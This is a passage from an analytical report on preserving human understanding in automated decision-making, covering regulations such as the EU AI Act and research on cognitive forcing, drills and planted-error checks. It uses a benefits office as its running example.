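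Their argument does work against a narrower version of the cost view, which holds that understanding is worthwhile only if it makes the system's output more accurate. A perfectly accurate benefits system would still apply a rule that somebody chose. Voters and legislators can't sensibly decide whether to keep that rule without understanding how it treats families with irregular wages. AI could explain this to them, but a correct answer stored in a computer wouldn't be enough, because they need to understand it themselves.

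The three purposes also change who should do the understanding and when, because none of them requires a reviewer to understand each decision before it takes effect. A mathematician can study a theorem for a year after a computer has checked it in an afternoon, and legislators can study a sample of stopped payments once a year. Curiosity would hardly justify asking a benefits officer to spend twenty minutes on every file while other families wait. The office could more easily justify using some of that time to explain to legislators, and to the families themselves, who gains and who loses when back pay counts as a single month's income.

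## Rules and practices that keep people able to understand

Regulators of some dangerous or costly systems already do not accept good results as a full substitute for understanding. A British nuclear operator, for example, can't satisfy its inspectors just by pointing to years without an accident. Other rules require much less. Many only oblige an organisation to tell people something about a system, which it can do by handing over a document, whether or not anyone learns from it. A duty to understand requires somebody who can explain the matter and act on it.

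### Nuclear sites and banks

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, publishes the principles its inspectors use to assess safety. One is that an operator should demonstrate "effective understanding" of its hazards and how it controls them. The operator does this in a *safety case*, a type of assurance case. Bloomfield argues that safety cases were originally meant to demonstrate and communicate understanding.

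Inspectors also expect the operator to be an *intelligent customer*. Contractors do much of the work on a nuclear site, but the operator stays responsible for safety. It therefore needs enough experts of its own to know what work it requires, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. These experts need not be able to do the work themselves. A licence condition also requires the operator to control any change in its organisation or staffing that may affect safety. The accounting firm that replaced its asset software and lost its expert had no comparable procedure, which would have required someone to ask what knowledge the firm would lose.

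To be an intelligent customer, the benefits office would need only one or two people who know how the software counts wages and can test the supplier's claims about it. They would also have to share what they knew with the officers who explain decisions to families.

American bank regulators took a similar approach to *model risk*, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, which roughly match the intentions, knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight.

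The 2011 guidance also covered models that banks buy. A supplier may keep its code secret, so a bank might have to rely more on testing the model's results. The bank should still keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they could adapt their model checks to their size and did not have to validate models every year. A manager who holds the cost view would approve, since a simple model that rarely changes may not justify annual validation.

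### Laws on automated decisions

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be enabled "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

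The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. The Act would probably cover a model that learned to score families from past cases, but probably not software that only applies rules written by people, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude such software. The back-pay fault could therefore fall outside Article 14, though it harms families as much as a fault in a learned model would.

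Article 14 requires that the officer be "enabled" to understand the system. A provider can supply clear instructions and a good interface without anyone checking what the officer has learned. The September draft in the Geneva weapons talks would likewise have ensured only that an understanding was possible. The officer's employer has to find competent people, but Article 14 sets no test of competence.

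These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 4 of the Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required providers and users of AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*. In its draft of the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed instead requiring itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Neither version required anyone to show that they understood a particular system. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice, so moving this duty matters less than the delay to Article 14.

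European data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Official guidelines from 2018 say that a decision still falls under this rule if a person's involvement is only a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who clicks "approve" without opening the payslips would struggle to meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

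California's privacy regulations use a similar test for businesses that make significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by January 2027. The rules do not cover public agencies, so they would not apply to the benefits office.

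| Rule | Who has the duty | What it asks about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear principles | The site operator | Demonstrate understanding of the hazards to the regulator |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | The bank | Have competent, independent people challenge its models |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider | Make it possible for overseers to understand its capacities and limits |
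| EU data-protection guidelines | The organisation making the decision | Use a reviewer competent to change the decision |
| California's regulations | The business making the decision | Use a reviewer who can interpret the output |

The European and Californian rules give businesses an incentive to overstate how much their reviewers understand, because a business whose reviewers qualify as human involvement escapes some or all of the duties that apply to automated decisions. To check such a claim, a regulator would have to look at what the reviewers did, such as how long they spent on a file and what they opened.

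Other rules require organisations to inform the people affected by automated decisions. California requires businesses to give notice before using automated decision-making technology and, on request, to explain how it worked in a person's case. In Europe, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the Court of Justice held in 2025 that handing over a complex formula is not enough. These duties can also lead an organisation to understand its automated decisions better, because somebody has to know how a decision was made before explaining it in plain words.

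### Writing down what people understand

Bloomfield proposes two documents that would require organisations to demonstrate their understanding. One, the *Understanding Basis*, sets out the case that people understand enough to make a particular decision. It identifies the evidence, assumptions and simplifications the case relies on, and the *defeaters*, which are reasons that would undermine the case if true. It should also allow for events that fit no existing category.

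In the *Personal Understanding Statement*, each participant sets out what they understand, why it is enough for their role, and what doubts remain. To write it, participants have to examine the Basis and consider which parts they trust least and whether anything makes them uneasy, even if they can't yet say why.

Suppose the head of the benefits office must decide whether to let officers use one click to approve files from families on regular wages. A payroll specialist would write the Understanding Basis. It might rest on 1,500 test files and the assumption that "regular" means the same amount every month. One defeater would be that some employers pay arrears in equal instalments, which makes irregular wages look regular. In her own statement, the head of the office would have to explain what would happen to those families and how she would find out. The documents would cover one decision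 about how to use the software, so no one would have to write them for each of the 300 files.

Anyone can copy a convincing statement or ask an AI to write one. Bloomfield therefore suggests testing reviewers by giving them plausible but faulty automated outputs, having them turn a formal argument into a coherent story, or asking them to defend the Basis without the automated help. He also wants *designed friction*, meaning pauses and prompts that make reviewers question an argument before accepting it.

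Bloomfield hopes that reviewers can concentrate on a few general theories while software assembles the rest of a safety argument, but he concedes that checking a theory may take as much understanding as reviewing the whole safety case. He describes the proposal as preliminary and has not tested whether it improves decisions.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Lin and colleagues recommend similar friction in everyday work. Before giving its answer, the software would prompt the user to state the goal, the main assumptions or what must hold true. In the benefits office, an officer might have to write down which months the wages were for before seeing the recommendation. Later prompts might ask what would follow if a payslip had a different date. Lin and colleagues did not test these prompts, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

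In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to make pictured meals healthier. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked alone. Others saw the AI's suggestion at once with an explanation, and in one version also a warning when the AI was uncertain. A third group used one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

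| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing group were more than three times as likely to identify the right ingredient as those who saw the suggestion at once. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. But people with no AI did much better on these questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. No form of forcing did significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that writing an answer first works better than simply waiting.

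Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that, when it was right, people identified the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The researchers did not report this comparison, and the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, some people were rejecting or ignoring good advice.

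That would matter a great deal with a more accurate system. If the software were right 98% of the time, the same effects would correct about four more errors per 1,000 recommendations but spoil about 49 correct recommendations. Trained officers would probably do better than people recruited online to judge carbohydrates. Still, the calculation is a reason to use the prompts only for files where errors are likely, such as those with irregular wages.

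Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, though the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs), but the differences in trust and preference could have arisen by chance. More worryingly, the more people trusted their version of the system or wanted to use it often, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its software by asking officers which version they liked could easily choose the less safe one.

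The benefits were also uneven. *Need for cognition* is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with both high and low need for cognition identify the right ingredient. But only those with a high need made significantly more correct decisions about the whole replacement, at 11% with forcing and 2% without it.

### Explainers, quizzes and drills

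Litt uses a different kind of friction for code that AI agents write. When an agent finishes a change, he has it write a document that first explains how the existing system works. The document then gives the purpose of the change and the main idea, sometimes with a figure he can manipulate, before going through the code in an order that makes sense to a reader. He reads this document before the code.

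A five-question quiz about the change comes at the end. Litt does not send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when he reviews theirs. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it stops work with an agent from going faster than he can understand it.

This is one engineer's habit, and he gives no figures on whether it helps him understand more or make fewer mistakes. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the questions, the quiz can miss the agent's own mistakes. An agent that wrongly assumes wages belong to the month they arrive may explain that assumption clearly and then test whether Litt has learned it. A colleague could add a question, or the quiz could include a prediction that someone checks by running the program.

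Storey suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-made change before it goes into use. She also wants teams to record why they made each change and meet regularly to rebuild their shared understanding. The rule would add a lot of work at a company where nobody reviews a third of the changes, and most changes don't need to be fully understood. A team could apply the rule only to code that is hard to replace or that affects people's money or safety. Storey lists signs that a team has waited too long, such as developers who hesitate to change anything because they fear breaking something else, or knowledge that only one or two people have.

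Drills test whether people still understand the work. Lin and colleagues call the capacity for oversight a perishable skill and want organisations to check it periodically with the AI switched off. Once a month, for instance, each officer might work out the income in ten old files from the payslips alone and say which she would refer to a specialist. Because the files are old, the office already knows the right answers, so marking is quick and no family has to wait for a payment.

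A drill also gives practice, but the experiment with airline pilots suggested that practising the same few problems may not help with new ones. The office should therefore keep changing the files and include some problems without warning the officers.

### Help that is meant to teach

Reviewers would need fewer drills if they learned from ordinary work with the software. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to encourage such learning by varying the help people received. Participants read about a fictitious person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. The software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or give no help.

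The researchers gave 142 people these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which actions earn a reward, to find the best kind of help for each situation. The choice depended on the person's need for cognition, their knowledge of the subject and how certain the AI was. One version of the software earned a reward when people chose correctly with help, and another when they later did well on questions without help.

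In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed at accuracy led to more correct choices than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, for example, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this version, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

It did this largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. That is a good strategy if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong, but the benefits software does not register the March figure as uncertain, so it would still show its recommendation.

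Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the version that aimed at learning than from the one that aimed at accuracy, but no more than from ordinary recommendations with explanations. People with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount from all of them. In the second experiment, the version that aimed at learning did no better than any other. Buçinca and colleagues had made the test longer but cut the practice questions from 21 to 15, which may have left people too little chance to learn.

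In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often. They may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing even though it pointed to the wrong answer. A practice that builds reviewers' knowledge over time could therefore make them miss more errors in the meantime, so an office would have to measure both learning and error detection.

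In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a revised version of the paper, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) say they know of only one technique shown to help people learn from this kind of AI assistance, and of one study supporting it. The technique is to give an explanation without a recommendation. Harvard's engineering school reports that the work has since appeared in a journal, and that Buçinca thinks poor interaction design could undermine the human oversight required by laws such as the AI Act.

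Letting people decide when to get help may not teach them much either. In an experiment with chess clubs, learners who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they wanted improved by 30%, while those who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the first group knew they relied on the AI too much but used it more and more. In the meal experiment, help on request was one form of cognitive forcing, and it reduced reliance on bad advice. But that session lasted about fifteen minutes, which gave people little time to form a habit of asking for help.

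### When checks become box-ticking

An officer who has to write down her reasoning before each recommendation will soon find the shortest sentence the software accepts. By the fiftieth file, she may be pasting in "wages checked". Lin and colleagues call this *ritualisation* and regard it as a rational response to an employer that rewards speed. If the office counts completed files and allows no time to answer the prompts, improving their wording will not help.

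One proposal is to use specific prompts that appear only when a case is new, uncertain or serious. "Which months do these wages cover?" is harder to answer without looking than "Have you checked the income?" Under the same proposal, organisations would give people credit for time spent reconstructing a case or referring it to someone else. Beginners and experts should get different prompts, since an experienced officer who has to explain the same simple rule every morning will look for a way around the system.

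Explanations can become a ritual too. Lin and colleagues use the term *explanation theatre* for reasons that persuade people instead of helping them find mistakes. A better explanation would draw attention to what might be wrong, such as the software's assumption that all the March wages were for work done in March. The officer could then check that assumption against the payslip.

Paperwork can't show whether any of this is working, because an officer who only completes the required steps may leave the same records as one who reads carefully. The office can distinguish them by planting errors, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Suppose the office put 40 altered files a year into each officer's queue. An officer who corrects 60% of errors would correct about 24 of them, and one who corrects 10% would correct about four. With the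 invented costs used earlier, review breaks even at 20%, or eight files.

At twenty minutes each, the 40 files would take about 13 hours a year. They would also give the officer more practice. If she normally sees ten real errors a year, she would now see fifty errors in total. The office would have to ensure that no planted error affected a real payment. It should also vary the planted errors, because officers could otherwise learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real ones.

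A poor result may not be the officer's fault. If nearly everyone misses the planted back pay, the cause is more likely to be the workload, the screen or the training.

### When nobody can understand enough

Sometimes no prompt or drill will give a reviewer enough understanding to do the job. She may have only two minutes per file, or the score may combine hundreds of features in a way that no one can explain. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The task is so uneventful that an ordinary person can't help letting their mind wander, and telling them to concentrate would achieve very little.

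For such cases, Lin and colleagues offer three options: redesign the system, narrow the reviewer's role, or move the responsibility.

Redesign is the best option when people don't understand something simple. The benefits office could have its software show the dates when the mother earned the wages, or replace a score that uses hundreds of features with one that uses six. The simpler score might be less accurate. If it wrongly stopped many more payments, the office would need to show that officers who understand the score catch enough errors to make up for the added harm to families.

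Narrowing the role means giving people only the decisions they can handle. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this, *conformal prediction*. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. It acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a set.

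The 95% is an average over past cases, so the figure may be much lower for a small group of families or after employers change how they pay. It would be safer for the benefits office to let the software continue payments by itself but never stop one. Officers would have fewer files to read and more time for each, and they would see every case in which a family could lose its income.

Moving responsibility away from the officer is fairer to her but does not by itself improve the decisions. Lin and colleagues argue that people should answer for outcomes only as far as they can check the system and intervene. Whoever sets the workload should therefore answer for the errors that officers miss because of it, and the supplier should answer for limits it knew about and did not disclose. An officer who can't do the review properly still has a duty to report that rather than pretend she has done it.

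Responsibility should also go to someone with the power to act on it. The head of the office can slow the queue, pay for tests or cancel the contract. A newly appointed "AI oversight lead" with no budget would be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. If nobody in the office or at the supplier can explain why a score is high, the office can still use the score to choose which files an officer reads first, but should not use it to stop a family's payment.
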